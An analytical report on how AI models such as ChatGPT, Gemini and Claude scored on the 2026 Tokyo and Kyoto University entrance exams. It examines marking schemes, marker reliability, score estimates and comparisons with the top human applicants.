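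Marking even short answers takes some judgement. Kyoto University accepts the word for rice in either of two scripts, and either of two names for the Huai River, in its answers to the 2026 world history paper (*令和8年度 京都大学一般選抜 解答又は解答例等及び出題意図 地理歴史（世界史探究）*, 2026). Another answer is the phrase "to conquer the southern Chen dynasty". If an applicant wrote "to unify China", which has the right idea in different words, a marker would have to decide whether that was close enough.

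### Partial credit

A marking scheme divides the points for a question among the elements of a good answer, so an incomplete answer still earns some of them. Universities rarely publish these rules, but Kyushu University's *歴史総合・日本史探究 標準解答例* (2026), the model answers to its Japanese history exam, includes one. The full answer to one question is *Oranda fūsetsugaki*, the reports on foreign affairs that Dutch traders supplied to the shogun's government. An applicant who writes only *fūsetsugaki*, without the word for "Dutch", gets part of the marks.

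Essays are harder to divide up. In an invented example, a 9-point question asks applicants to explain in at most 90 characters why a canal town declined after a railway opened nearby. A full answer states three facts: the railway was cheaper, merchants stopped using the canal, and the town's toll income fell. It also explains three connections: the merchants left because the railway was cheaper, the tolls fell because the merchants left, and the town declined because it lived on the tolls. One applicant states all three facts but explains none of the connections.

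If each fact earns 2 points and each connection earns 1, this applicant gets 6 out of 9, or 67 percent. If each fact earns 1 point and each connection earns 2, the same answer gets 3, or 33 percent. Both schemes are reasonable. A marker who mostly wants to know whether applicants have learned the material would choose the first, and one who wants to see whether they can explain a historical change would choose the second.

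Suppose another applicant includes all the facts and connections but writes 120 characters. The marker might stop reading at the 90th character, deduct a fixed 2 points, or give the answer 0. The same essay could get 7 points or 0, depending on how the marker treats its length.

Mathematics markers also have to decide how many points to deduct for a gap in a proof. An applicant may find where a curve's slope is zero and call that point the minimum without showing that the curve doesn't go lower elsewhere. One marker might take off 2 points out of 20 for this and another 5. But a proof with no gaps gets full marks under any sensible scheme. ChatGPT's perfect mathematics scores therefore depend much less on Kawaijuku's scheme than its history scores do.

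### What the universities publish and what they keep private

Kyoto University publishes answers to questions that have one correct answer, and sample answers to some others. Where it considers a sample inappropriate, it publishes only a statement of intent, which describes what the question was meant to test. *令和8年度 京都大学一般選抜 解答又は解答例等及び出題意図 地理歴史（日本史探究）* (2026), which covers the Japanese history paper, lists answers to 70 short questions, counting each part separately, but gives only a one-sentence statement of intent for each of the two essays. One essay was meant to test whether applicants accurately understood the basics of how regents governed at the imperial court. The other covered new developments in the economy of the Kamakura period (roughly the 13th century).

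Kyoto's statement for the world history essay gives a little more detail. Applicants had to use figures and a table to describe how China industrialised against the background of the First World War, and then explain how politics changed as industry changed Chinese society. A marker can tell from this that an essay only about industrialisation is incomplete. The statement doesn't give the number of points for the political half or for using the table.

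Kyoto's exam papers show the points for its questions, but not how markers divide those points within an essay. The university also warns that any sample answer is only one possibility, and it doesn't answer questions about its samples or statements. Prep-school instructors therefore can't ask it whether a particular omission loses 2 points or 5.

The University of Tokyo also publishes statements of intent. One, *「地理歴史（世界史）」の出題の意図*, covers a world history exam from an earlier year, in which applicants read part of a 1964 speech by U Thant, then Secretary-General of the United Nations. They had to describe the setbacks that newly independent countries suffered in the 1960s, using four given terms as a guide. They also had to explain how the economic gap between rich and poor countries arose and what governments had done about it. An applicant could use all four terms correctly and still write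 a poor answer if they didn't connect the terms to the speech.

Kyushu University publishes much more. Its *歴史総合・世界史探究 標準解答例* (2026) includes a 591-character model essay for a 30-point world history question. The essay covers Britain's wars with the Dutch, the Atlantic slave trade, the use of government bonds to pay for wars with France, and the damage in Africa and the plantation colonies. But the model essay doesn't show how many points an applicant would lose by leaving out the bonds.

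Kawaijuku's instructors therefore had to write or adapt their own marking schemes, which they are well placed to do because the school prepares students for both exams. But they could only estimate how Tokyo marks, so they may have been stricter than the university in some subjects and more lenient in others. Nobody outside the university can check this without its scheme.

The instructors presumably marked ChatGPT's answers as they mark a student's practice exam, with the same partial credit and the same deductions for gaps and excess length. The purpose was to compare ChatGPT with successful applicants, which would have required the same marking to be fair, and the instructors did take off points for overlong answers. None of the press reports confirms this, though, or describes the marking schemes. The universities' own markers gave the human scores used in the comparison.

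### The faulty question in Kyoto's Japanese history paper

The standards can also change after an exam. One short question in Kyoto's 2026 Japanese history paper concerned a 1924 women's suffrage declaration. Applicants had to name the law that restricted who could take part in political meetings at the time. Kyoto's expected answer was the Public Order and Police Law of 1900.

But according to some school textbooks, an amendment in 1922 allowed adult women to attend such meetings. An applicant who had learned this would know that the expected law no longer fitted the question. Kyoto University accepted the objection and ruled that applicants couldn't reach a correct answer. It published a notice about the error on 10 March 2026, seven weeks before LifePrompt announced its results.

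Kyoto's sample answers mention the ruling but not how the university adjusted the marks. Other universities handled errors that year in different ways. A history exam at Gakushuin University, a private university in Tokyo, had "shogun" instead of "former shogun". The university decided in February that the mistake made it impossible to identify the right answer and gave everyone the marks for that question. Kobe University misprinted one character of a chemistry term in five places. It told most applicants about the mistake during the exam, but those at one site had already finished. After marking the papers, Kobe decided the misprint had not stopped anyone from answering and gave no extra marks.

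If Kyoto also gave everyone the marks, the ruling gave full marks to applicants who left the question blank and added nothing for those who wrote the expected answer. ChatGPT's score could depend on whether the instructors applied the ruling. If it named the law of 1900, it would get the marks either way, but if it replied that no law fitted because of the 1922 amendment, it would get them only under the ruling. A model with more detailed knowledge of the period would be more likely to give the second answer.

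The paper is worth 100 points and has 70 short answers and two essays, so a short answer is worth at most about 1.4 points on average. That is small compared with the 37 points by which ChatGPT beat the best applicant to Kyoto's Faculty of Law. The same problem could make a difference of several points in an essay, if the university accepts an interpretation that Kawaijuku's instructors reject, or the other way round.

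### Scores by subject

The press has reported scores for fewer than half of the 11 subjects at each university. The table combines figures from Kyodo News, Asia Business Daily and Sankei Human Learning. Percentages are score rates (points earned as a share of points available).

| Second-stage paper, 2026 | ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (two papers at each university) | Full marks on all four | Full marks on three | Not published |
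| Chemistry, Kyoto | Full marks | Not published | Not published |
| Physics and chemistry overall | Over 90% | Not published | Full marks in Tokyo physics |
| English, apparently Tokyo | About 90% | Not published | Not published |
| World history, Tokyo | 25% | 80% | Not published |
| Japanese history, Tokyo | Weak, no figure | 70% | Highest of the three |
| Japanese, Tokyo | Weak, no figure | Not published | Not published |

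Asia Business Daily's English article gives Claude a perfect score in Tokyo's "Department of Physics", which must mean the physics paper. The article doesn't specify the university where Claude led in Japanese history, but it discusses that result together with Gemini's 70 percent at Tokyo.

ChatGPT's mathematics scores are the most impressive in the table. Sankei Human Learning notes that the 2026 mathematics questions were widely considered difficult, and an earlier OpenAI model had earned only 38 of 120 points on Tokyo's science mathematics paper the year before. A separate test by Nagase gives the marking some independent support. Nagase ran and marked that test itself, and GPT-5.2 again got full marks on Tokyo's humanities mathematics paper, as did newer versions of Claude and Gemini.

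ChatGPT's score on Tokyo's Japanese paper can be estimated from its total of 503 out of 550 on the science set. If its Common Test score was about 97 percent, as it was for the humanities set, that contributed about 107 points and left 396 from the second stage. Mathematics accounts for 120 of those, English for about 108, and physics and chemistry, where it scored over 90 percent, for 108 to 120. That leaves roughly 48 to 60 points out of 80 for Japanese. So ChatGPT struggled with the Japanese paper but probably still scored 60 to 75 percent.

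The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini was much larger in world history, where ChatGPT earned 15 of the 60 points and Gemini earned 48. Gemini also had the higher humanities total at Tokyo. If LifePrompt included world history in that total, the 33-point difference could alone explain why Gemini's was higher.

### Which paper the 25 percent covers

The reports differ on what ChatGPT's lowest score, 25 percent, covers. Kyodo News applies it to essay-style questions in subjects like world history, which suggests a weakness across several papers. Asia Business Daily, citing the Nikkei's article, gives it as the score for the University of Tokyo's world history paper alone.

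The 25 percent score must be for Tokyo's world history paper, because the broader description is inconsistent with ChatGPT's humanities total of 452 out of 550. At most 110 of those points could have come from the Common Test, so ChatGPT earned at least 342 in the second stage, including 80 in mathematics and about 108 in English. If it had earned only 25 percent on both of its history or geography papers, they would have added 30 points, and it would have needed at least 124 in Japanese, where the maximum is 120 and where it did poorly.

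It is less certain that the 25 percent covers the whole of that paper. Tokyo's world history exam usually includes short factual questions as well as essays, and a model with good knowledge should get most of the short questions right. If ChatGPT did, and the figure covers the whole paper, it earned almost nothing for the essays. Alternatively, the 25 percent may be its score on the essays only, which would fit Kyodo's words "essay-style questions". In that case, its score for the full paper was higher than 15 points. Asia Business Daily's wording suggests that the figure covers the whole paper, but the article is a translated summary of the Nikkei's report and may have dropped a qualification.

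The humanities total also hints at which papers LifePrompt counted. With about 107 points from the Common Test and only 15 from world history, ChatGPT would have needed about 142 of the remaining 180 points, or 79 percent, in Japanese and one other history or geography paper. That would be a high score for a model that struggled with both Japanese and history, so either its other paper was geography and it did very well there, or LifePrompt left world history out of the total.

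### The instructors' comments

The Kawaijuku instructors said ChatGPT scored low in world history because it had "knowledge but weak logical connections". The applicant in the invented example has the same weakness, stating the right facts without explaining how one led to another. The instructors' explanation also fits ChatGPT's much better world history result on the Common Test, where it only had to choose between options.

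But weak connections alone may not explain a score as low as 25 percent. Under the stricter of the two invented schemes, an answer with every fact and no connections still got 33 percent. ChatGPT may also have chosen facts that were true but didn't answer the question, which a marker could describe in the same way. Deductions for overlong answers may have lowered the score too. Asia Business Daily mentions them immediately after the world history score, but doesn't say which papers they applied to. If the instructors gave nothing to an essay over the limit, one long essay could have lost ChatGPT a large share of the paper's marks. Marks lost that way would reflect a failure to follow an instruction and wouldn't be evidence about its understanding of history.

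The instructors had a much better opinion of the mathematics. They called the reasoning in ChatGPT's answers to Tokyo's science paper extremely sophisticated, and much closer to model answers than in 2025. The model tested in 2025 had made mistakes in its explanations and left out too much detail. Instructors who marked the tests in both years also found the written arguments significantly better in 2026.

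These comments suggest that ChatGPT improved in mathematics partly because its writing improved. A model can find the right number and still lose most of the points if it skips the steps that justify the result. The comments also show that the instructors compared ChatGPT's work with model answers, presumably Kawaijuku's own. This is reasonable in mathematics, where a different valid proof is easy to recognise. It is riskier in history, because an essay that makes a different but defensible choice of facts may look incomplete beside the model answer.

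According to Asia Business Daily, the Nikkei thought the differences in history scores reflected each model's training data and characteristics. That may be right, but a single exam can't establish it, because each history paper has only a few essay questions and a model that misreads one can lose a third of its score. Gemini's 80 percent shows that a language model could write history essays to which these instructors gave high marks.

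### How reliable the marking was

The press accounts refer to "instructors" and "teachers", so more than one person took part, but they don't give the number. None of them mentions double marking, in which two people mark an answer separately and then average their scores or discuss the difference. Whether answers were double-marked matters more than the number of instructors, since Kawaijuku could have used ten and still had only one for each subject.

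Double marking reduces the influence of any one marker's opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that individual markers' scores for a 60-point history paper have a standard deviation of 6 points. Averaging two independent markers' scores would reduce that to 6/√2, or about 4.2 points, and averaging four would reduce it to 3. Averaging doesn't help if all the markers follow a scheme that is stricter than the university's, since they would all make the same error.

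Markers disagree far more in some subjects than in others. In *Marking consistency metrics* (2018), Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, estimated that about 96 percent of mathematics students but only about 56 percent of history students received the grade that a senior examiner's marking would have given them. Many of the history students who got a different grade were probably only a mark or two from a boundary, so a small difference in marking could have changed their grade. But those examiners had official mark schemes and shared training, while Kawaijuku's instructors had to work out for themselves what the universities wanted.

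ChatGPT's full marks in mathematics are therefore fairly reliable, but its exact scores in history and Japanese are much less so. Still, ordinary disagreement between markers can't easily explain the 33-point gap between ChatGPT and Gemini in world history. With the invented standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two essay papers would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, and the actual gap was almost four times that.

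The instructors very probably knew that they were marking AI answers. Those who had also marked the 2025 test compared the two years' models, which would have been hard to do without knowing that AI had written the answers. Someone could have told them after the marking, but nothing in the reports suggests this. ChatGPT's typed answers would also have looked different from applicants' handwritten ones. It is unclear whether the instructors knew which company's model had written each answer.

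Knowing that AI wrote an answer can affect how a reader judges it. *The artificial intelligence disclosure penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2025) reports 16 experiments in which more than 27,000 participants rated creative writing lower when told that AI had been involved in producing it. Those participants were judging stories and poems by taste rather than marking exams against a scheme, so the effect on trained instructors could be much smaller. It would also depend on the subject, because an instructor who dislikes AI writing can more easily mark down an essay for a thin argument than take points off a complete proof.

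Bias could also have raised ChatGPT's marks. Fluent, well-organised prose can make a weak argument look better than it is, and an instructor who expects a powerful model to be right may check its steps less carefully. Kawaijuku was also a partner in the project, which would attract more attention if ChatGPT did well, although a school that sells exam preparation has no obvious reason to want a chatbot to come first.

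A general bias against AI can't explain ChatGPT's low world history score, because Gemini did well on the same paper, presumably with the same instructors. A bias against ChatGPT in particular could explain it if the instructors knew which model wrote each answer, but there is no evidence of such a bias. LifePrompt could have ruled out both by having someone copy the models' essays onto answer sheets by hand, mixing them with students' practice essays, and having two instructors mark each essay without knowing that any came from an AI.

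## How the totals compare with the top passing scores

LifePrompt compared ChatGPT's totals with the top passing scores, the highest totals among each university's admitted applicants. ChatGPT scored higher in all four comparisons for which the press gave figures. In the table, ChatGPT's totals and the Tokyo maximum scores come from Kyodo News, and the Kyoto maximum scores come from Kyoto University's 2027 guide book.

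| | Full marks | ChatGPT | Top passing score | Lead | Lead as share of second-stage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, Natural Sciences III | 550 | 503 | 453 | 50 | 11% |
| Tokyo, Humanities III | 550 | 452 | 434 | 18 | 4% |
| Kyoto, Law | 885 | 771 | 734.91 | 36 | 6% |
| Kyoto, medicine | 1,275 | 1,176 | 1,098.25 | 78 | 8% |

Kyodo News gave Kyoto's top passing scores as 734 and 1,098, which match the guide book's figures with the decimals dropped. The decimals were probably dropped from Tokyo's figures too, since the newspapers printed ChatGPT's science total as 503 and a Korean broadcast gave it as 503.59. The actual leads could therefore differ from those in the table by up to one point, which would not change any of the rankings.

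The press attributes the two top Tokyo scores to the university's announcement. According to the Japanese article in Sankei Human Learning's lesson, they are the highest scores in the entire humanities and science groups, so nobody admitted to the other four categories did better. AcademicJobs' *Breaking Down UTokyo's 2026 General Selection Announcement* (2026) counts 2,990 successful applicants out of 8,329. In each group, ChatGPT's total was higher than every successful applicant's.

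### Gemini and Claude

Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496 points in science, also beating the best applicant to Natural Sciences III. Asia Business Daily reports that Gemini scored higher than ChatGPT in the humanities at Tokyo but doesn't give its total. That total must have been at least 452, above the top human score of 434, so Gemini also outscored the best applicants in all six Tokyo categories. In science, ChatGPT led Gemini by only 7 points, and a grader who read one or two Japanese answers slightly differently could have closed that gap.

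The press reports include no totals for Claude Opus 4.5. Asia Business Daily says only that the model exceeded the passing thresholds in every category, including Natural Sciences III and Kyoto's medical course. Its scores could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range. In Natural Sciences III, the lowest and highest totals in 2025 were 104 points apart.

Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) says that all three models beat every human applicant, but the only result it gives for Claude's totals is that they exceeded the passing thresholds. The confusion may come from the Nikkei's remark that all the models performed at the level of top candidates, which a model can do without beating the best one.

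### Kyoto's other faculties

ChatGPT beat the top passing score in every faculty at Kyoto and every category at Tokyo, according to Asia Business Daily's summary of the Nikkei article. The press published ChatGPT's totals only for Law and medicine, but the official top passing scores show where the margin is most likely to be small. The table combines figures from Kyoto University's 2027 guide book and the previous year's edition.

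| Faculty or course | Full marks | Top passing score, 2025 | Top passing score, 2026 | 2026 score rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Human Studies, humanities | 825 | 631.41 | 637.33 | 77% |
| Integrated Human Studies, science | 825 | 610.75 | 583.50 | 71% |
| Letters | 750 | 597.05 | 638.46 | 85% |
| Education, humanities | 915 | 679.45 | 659.55 | 72% |
| Education, science | 915 | 701.82 | 653.80 | 71% |
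| Law | 885 | 738.38 | 734.91 | 83% |
| Economics, humanities | 850 | 692.00 | 696.62 | 82% |
| Economics, science | 950 | 779.95 | 669.87 | 71% |
| Science | 1,225 | 1,019.00 | 996.00 | 81% |
| Medicine | 1,275 | 1,105.87 | 1,098.25 | 86% |
| Human Health Sciences | 1,025 | 697.00 | 674.16 | 66% |
| Pharmaceutical Sciences | 920 | 698.20 | 685.10 | 74% |
| Engineering, highest of six courses | 1,025 | 843.87 | 822.62 | 80% |
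| Agriculture | 1,050 | 854.08 | 787.40 | 75% |

ChatGPT earned 92 percent of the available points in medicine, and the best applicants to the other science courses earned between 66 and 81 percent. Its lead over those applicants was probably large, even though each faculty weights the subjects differently.

The comparison is closest for the Faculty of Letters, where the best applicant earned 85 percent. ChatGPT earned 87 percent in Law, the only humanities faculty for which its total is public. At that rate, it would have scored about 653 out of 750 in Letters, roughly 15 points more than the best applicant. But its percentage would be lower if Letters gives less weight than Law to mathematics, where ChatGPT got full marks. The Nikkei presumably had the actual total, but nobody else can check the comparison without it.

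### Estimated scores on the written papers

LifePrompt's totals combine the Common Test with the second-stage exam, and the press didn't report the two parts separately. Kyodo News reported that ChatGPT scored 97 percent on the Common Test, which is worth about 107 points at Tokyo. Subtracting those points from the totals gives an estimated second-stage score of 396 out of 440 (90 percent) in science and 345 (78 percent) in the humanities.

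The more precise total of 503.59 allows a check on the science estimate. Each Common Test point adds 0.11 to a Tokyo total. If the instructors gave only whole points on the written papers, the .59 must come from the Common Test. Only one whole-number score from 900 to 1,000 produces that ending:

969 × 0.11 = 106.59

503.59 − 106.59 = 397

So ChatGPT probably scored 969 out of 1,000 on the Common Test and 397 out of 440 on the second-stage exam. A score of 969 rounds to the 97 percent that LifePrompt announced. The match could be luck, since about one in ten possible endings would also give 97 percent. Still, it suggests that LifePrompt used the university's own formula and that the broadcast had the right total.

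The best applicant to Natural Sciences III in 2025 had a total of 473.06, according to the University of Tokyo. By the same arithmetic, using whole points and the range of Common Test scores in that category, the applicant must have scored either 946 on the Common Test and 369 on the second stage, or 846 and 380. The applicant therefore earned 84 or 86 percent of the second-stage points, compared with ChatGPT's 90 percent on the following year's papers.

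ChatGPT's total was 18 points higher than the best Humanities III applicant's, but its lead on the written papers may have been smaller. If the applicant scored 900 on the Common Test, almost 8 of the 18 points came from that multiple-choice test, and ChatGPT led by only about 10 points on the written papers, which are worth 440. If the applicant matched ChatGPT on the Common Test, the whole lead came from the written papers.

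A similar estimate for Kyoto gives ChatGPT about 495 of the 600 second-stage points in law (82 percent) and about 909 of 1,000 in medicine (91 percent). These figures are rougher than Tokyo's because Kyoto's medical course converts each Common Test subject separately, but they follow the same pattern of about 90 percent in science and about 80 percent in the humanities.

### How generous the marking would have to be

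If Kawaijuku's instructors marked more generously than the universities' own markers, some of ChatGPT's lead comes from the marking. Generous marking could have raised the mathematics scores only slightly, so the table covers the other papers. The last column shows how many extra points per 100 available the instructors would have had to give to produce the whole lead.

| | Second-stage points outside mathematics | ChatGPT's lead | Extra points per 100 that would explain the lead |
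|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, science | 320 | 50 | 16 |
| Tokyo, humanities | 360 | 18 | 5 |
| Kyoto, Law | 450 | 36 | 8 |
| Kyoto, medicine | 750 | 78 | 10 |

Five extra points per 100 is one extra point on every 20-point question. Two experienced teachers could easily differ by that much on a history essay or a passage of Japanese. If Kawaijuku's scheme was slightly more lenient than Tokyo's, the best human applicant would have come out ahead. It is just as possible that the instructors were too strict by 5 points per 100, in which case ChatGPT's real lead in the humanities was 36 points.

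The science lead is much harder to explain by generous marking. ChatGPT scored over 90 percent in physics and chemistry, where most answers are either right or wrong, so most of the 50-point lead would have to come from Japanese and English. Those two papers are worth 200 points together, so the instructors would have had to overmark them by about 25 points per 100.

Markers also make random errors, which partly cancel out across papers. Suppose that these errors have a standard deviation of 10 percent of a paper's points in Japanese, history and geography, 5 percent in English and the sciences, and 2 points in mathematics. For the humanities total, the combined standard deviation is

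√(12² + 6² + 6² + 6² + 2²) = 16 points

With errors that size, there is about a 13 percent chance that error-free marking would have put ChatGPT below the best applicant. For the science total, the same assumptions give a standard deviation of 11 points, and the lead of 50 points is more than four times that. The percentages are invented, but under any realistic choice of them, marking errors could plausibly account for the humanities lead.

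In a separate test, Nagase reported that GPT-5.2 scored at least 80 percent on Tokyo's papers in both the humanities and science groups. That is at least 352 points out of 440, and adding ChatGPT's 107 from the Common Test gives at least 459. Even 459 would beat the highest human score by about 6 points in science and 25 in the humanities. Nagase used typed questions and its own marking scheme, so this isn't a second marking of the same answers, but it does mean that ChatGPT's first place doesn't depend only on marking by Kawaijuku's instructors.

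### The choice of history and geography papers

Humanities applicants to the University of Tokyo must choose two of the three history and geography papers before the exam, while LifePrompt could have chosen two after seeing ChatGPT's scores. The choice matters because ChatGPT scored 25 percent in world history, which is 15 of 60 points if the figure covers the whole paper.

If LifePrompt left world history out, ChatGPT earned about 157 of the 240 points in Japanese, Japanese history and geography. That is its 345 points minus 80 for mathematics and about 108 for English. If it earned the same share of the points on each of the three papers, it scored about 39 out of 60 in both Japanese history and geography. Replacing either with world history would lower the total by 24 points to 428, 6 points below the best applicant's.

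An applicant with these same scores who picked two of the three papers at random would average 436 points, only 2 above the highest human score. Most of the 18-point lead would therefore come from choosing the two best-scoring papers.

If LifePrompt did count world history, the published 452 would understate what ChatGPT could have scored, because swapping world history for any paper on which the model did better would raise the total. The press reports don't name the two papers.

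Gemini's total depends less on this choice. It scored 80 percent in world history and 70 percent in Japanese history, so swapping one for the other would change its total by only 6 points. Its geography score is unpublished, but on the available figures, Gemini's result is better evidence than ChatGPT's that an AI model could outscore Tokyo's best humanities applicant.

In science, the choice of subjects could hardly have changed the outcome. ChatGPT earned between 108 and 120 points in physics and chemistry together. To lose its 50-point lead, it would have had to score below about 48 to 58 percent on a different pair, such as biology and earth science. At Kyoto, law applicants take one history or geography paper worth 100 points, so switching papers would have to lower ChatGPT's score by 36 points to erase its lead. Its uneven history results make that possible, but it is less likely than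 at Tokyo because Kyoto's history papers include many short factual questions.

### One applicant in one year

A top passing score is a single person's total, so one unusually strong applicant can raise it a great deal. In Kyoto's Faculty of Letters, the maximum rose by 41 points from 2025 to 2026 while the average for admitted applicants fell by almost 4. Scaled to Tokyo's 550 points, that rise would be about 30 points, more than ChatGPT's lead in the humanities. In the science group of Kyoto's Faculty of Economics, which admits fewer than 30 people, the maximum fell by 110 points.

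Tokyo's top passing scores were steadier. The table gives the University of Tokyo's figures for 2024 and 2025 and figures from press reports for 2026.

| Tokyo category | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities I | 441.62 | 438.54 | no higher than 434 |
| Humanities II | 432.66 | 418.42 | no higher than 434 |
| Humanities III | 426.16 | 420.03 | 434 |
| Natural Sciences I | 446.68 | 444.05 | no higher than 453 |
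| Natural Sciences II | 431.30 | 423.86 | no higher than 453 |
| Natural Sciences III | 464.19 | 473.06 | 453 |

In both earlier years, the top humanities applicant was in Humanities I, with about 442 and 439 points. ChatGPT's 452 in humanities was 10 and 13 points higher than those totals, and its 503 in science was 39 and 30 points higher than the top science scores. These comparisons are approximate because the exams change every year and can vary in difficulty.

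The 2026 papers seem to have been harder for science applicants. Nagase judged that Tokyo's science mathematics had become more difficult, and the top score in Natural Sciences III fell by 20 points. ChatGPT still got full marks in mathematics, so the harder paper probably widened its lead. But hard papers don't necessarily lower the strongest applicants' scores as much as everyone else's. At Kyoto, the average total of applicants admitted to medicine fell by 52 points, from 992.65 to 940.75, while the best applicant's total fell by less than 8.

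The maximum also covers only people the university admitted. At Kyoto, 251 people sat the medical course exam in 2026 and 105 passed. Kyoto can reject a medical applicant after the interview, so someone with a higher total could in principle have failed. That is unlikely for a top scorer, but it means ChatGPT beat the best successful applicant and not necessarily everyone who took the exam.

ChatGPT's total also leaves out other requirements. Besides the interview, applicants to Natural Sciences III must submit a statement of reasons. Kyoto admitted another 171 people in 2026 through a separate selection process that considers school records, study plans and, in some faculties, interviews or essays. The top second-stage scores don't reflect those people's strengths.

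### Passing and coming first

ChatGPT beat the lowest passing total by much more than it beat the highest. In Kyoto's Faculty of Law, the lowest passing total was 558.08 points, and ChatGPT scored 213 points more. It would have failed only if it had lost more than 40 percent of its estimated second-stage points. In medicine, its margin was 299 points, about a third of its second-stage score.

Tokyo's minimum passing scores for 2025 allow a rough comparison. ChatGPT's science score of 503 was 134 points above the minimum for Natural Sciences III, and its humanities score of 452 was 116 points above the highest of the three humanities minimums. No plausible marking error or choice of papers would turn either result into a failure.

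ChatGPT ranked first on total points but scored 25 percent in world history. The average applicant admitted to Humanities III in 2025 earned roughly 55 percent of the second-stage points. Tokyo doesn't publish human scores by subject, but if people did about as well in world history as on the other papers, most of the students ChatGPT outranked would have beaten it in that subject. Its full marks in mathematics more than made up for the low world history score. The best human applicant probably had more even scores.

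### Kurihara's objection and Endo's reading

Satoshi Kurihara, a professor at Keio University who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News that people and AI should not compete on the same playing field. He argued that AI is very good at absorbing existing data, so high scores are as natural for it as fast arithmetic is for a calculator. He thought people were still better at creating new value, and he called for rethinking entrance exams that test applicants' memory and calculation skills.

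Kurihara's objection applies to the conclusion that ChatGPT is more capable than the students it outscored, not to the totals themselves. He has a good case that the conditions were unequal, because ChatGPT had trained on far more text than any applicant could read and worked without the applicants' time pressure. A student who scores 453 after a few years of study has shown an ability to learn, which ChatGPT's score of 503 doesn't measure.

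The calculator comparison fits the results less well, because a calculator carries out steps that a person has chosen, while ChatGPT had to find and write out a proof for each new mathematics problem. World history was its worst reported paper, but should have been one of its best if its advantage were mostly stored knowledge. Replacing memory questions with reasoning questions might therefore do little to keep AI from scoring well. Universities can still use either kind to choose among applicants, as long as nobody can consult a chatbot in the exam room.

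LifePrompt's head, Satoshi Endo, told Kyodo News that AI's abilities were already well documented and that companies should adopt it with their operations 10 to 20 years from now in mind. In his October 2025 slides, Endo said the company uses entrance exams because most Japanese people are familiar with them. He also compared AI to a remote employee who takes assignments from a manager and reports back.

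This argument depends on whether exam performance carries over to office work, and the totals provide little evidence about that. An exam paper contains a fixed set of questions with all the necessary material, while an employee often has to find missing information and work out what the customer wants. The argument doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT came first, because an employer would have little reason to care whether a model scored 18 points above the best humanities applicant or 6 points below.

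Endo told the Tokyo education council that children should learn to explain their thinking clearly to AI and not accept its answers uncritically. He said Japanese and mathematics were especially important for this. ChatGPT's world history answers illustrate the risk of uncritical acceptance, since a reader who doesn't know the history might notice the facts but miss the weak connections between them.

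## Earlier and independent tests on the same kind of exam

Japanese researchers were testing computers on University of Tokyo entrance questions long before ChatGPT existed. In 2011 the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute, started a project called "Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?". From 2013 its software took mock exams, mostly practice papers that prep schools and publishers write for applicants. NII's *センター試験模試6科目で偏差値50以上* (2016) reports that the software earned 80 of 120 points that year on a mock of Tokyo's mathematics paper for science applicants, while the students who sat it averaged 30.8. The software solved four of the six questions completely and left the other two blank. One program translated the Japanese text into formal expressions, and an algebra program then solved them.

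The same project earned only 16 of 60 points on a mock world history paper. Nine of those came from one-word answers, and a long essay of up to 540 characters earned 3 points out of 20. ChatGPT's 25 percent in 2026, if it covers the whole paper, is 15 points out of 60. The papers and markers were different, so the similar scores don't mean that AI made no progress in history in ten years. Students averaged 14.5 points on the mock, so a score of about 25 percent was normal. Those students were still preparing, and the people Tokyo admits presumably do much better, but prep-school markers evidently often give low scores for world history essays.

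NII also disclosed how much people had helped. On two multiple-choice mathematics papers, the software scored 70 and 59 out of 100 after researchers corrected parts of its translation of the questions. Without the corrections, it would have scored 43 on each. Where several teams entered the same subject, NII counted the best team's score.

### GPT-4 in 2024 and o1 in 2025

LifePrompt gave AI models the University of Tokyo's own exam in March 2024 and March 2025, according to Endo's slides. Kyodo News reports that GPT-4 failed to reach the minimum passing score in 2024 and that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, passed in 2025. According to the Japan Forward article that Sankei Human Learning adapted, ChatGPT did not qualify for any faculty in 2024.

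The press accounts don't give GPT-4's total, but if it qualified nowhere, it scored below both the lowest science total and the lowest humanities total that won a place in 2024. Official University of Tokyo records put these at 314.14 out of 550, in Natural Sciences II, and 331.02, in Humanities I.

An applicant with GPT-4's Common Test score might not have reached the second stage. Kyodo News put that score at 66 percent for the Humanities I set of papers, or about 594 of the 900 points then available. The lowest score to pass the first-stage screening was 623 in Humanities III. In the three science categories, the lowest passing scores were between 682 and 703, so GPT-4 would very probably have fallen short there too. The University of Tokyo didn't screen applicants by score for Humanities I or II that year.

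The Nikkei, LifePrompt and Kawaijuku ran the 2025 test together, and Kawaijuku's instructors marked it, including the written answers. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, summarised the result in a government presentation that April, citing the Nikkei. *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* (2025) gives o1 a total of 374 points and DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, 369. The pass mark for Natural Sciences III was 368.7.

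Both models passed narrowly. The university's table gives the exact minimum as 368.67, so o1 beat it by about 5 points and R1 by a fraction of a point. If marking errors had a standard deviation of 11 points, the figure invented earlier for the science total, the chance that error-free marking would have failed o1 is about 30 percent, and for R1 it is close to 50 percent. The real uncertainty was probably larger, because o1's mathematics answers were incomplete and markers had to decide how much partial credit to give.

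Whether o1 passed also depends heavily on the category. Its 374 points were 21 below the average for people admitted to Natural Sciences III in 2025, but 25 above the average for Natural Sciences I. It would have failed under the 2024 minimum for Natural Sciences III, which was 380.48.

### The company official's "last year"

A Yomiuri story carried by Asia News Network seems to contradict o1's pass in 2025. It quotes a LifePrompt official as saying that last year, which would be 2025, ChatGPT "did not even reach within the range of passing the exams".

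The official almost certainly meant 2024, because the same sentence says it took "only two years" to get the top score, which fits a failure in 2024 and a first place in 2026. The Japanese word for "the year before last" is the word for "last year" with one extra character in front, so a translator could easily have mixed them up. The 2025 scores and the university's own minimum support Kyodo's account regardless of what the official said.

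### Mathematics from 38 to 120

ChatGPT's score on Tokyo's science mathematics paper rose from 38 points in 2025 to the full 120 in 2026, according to the Yomiuri story. This rise accounts for most of its improvement in science. The next table splits the totals into parts, using the earlier estimate of 397 second-stage points for 2026 and an assumed Common Test score of 91 percent for o1 on the science set, the same as its score on the humanities set.

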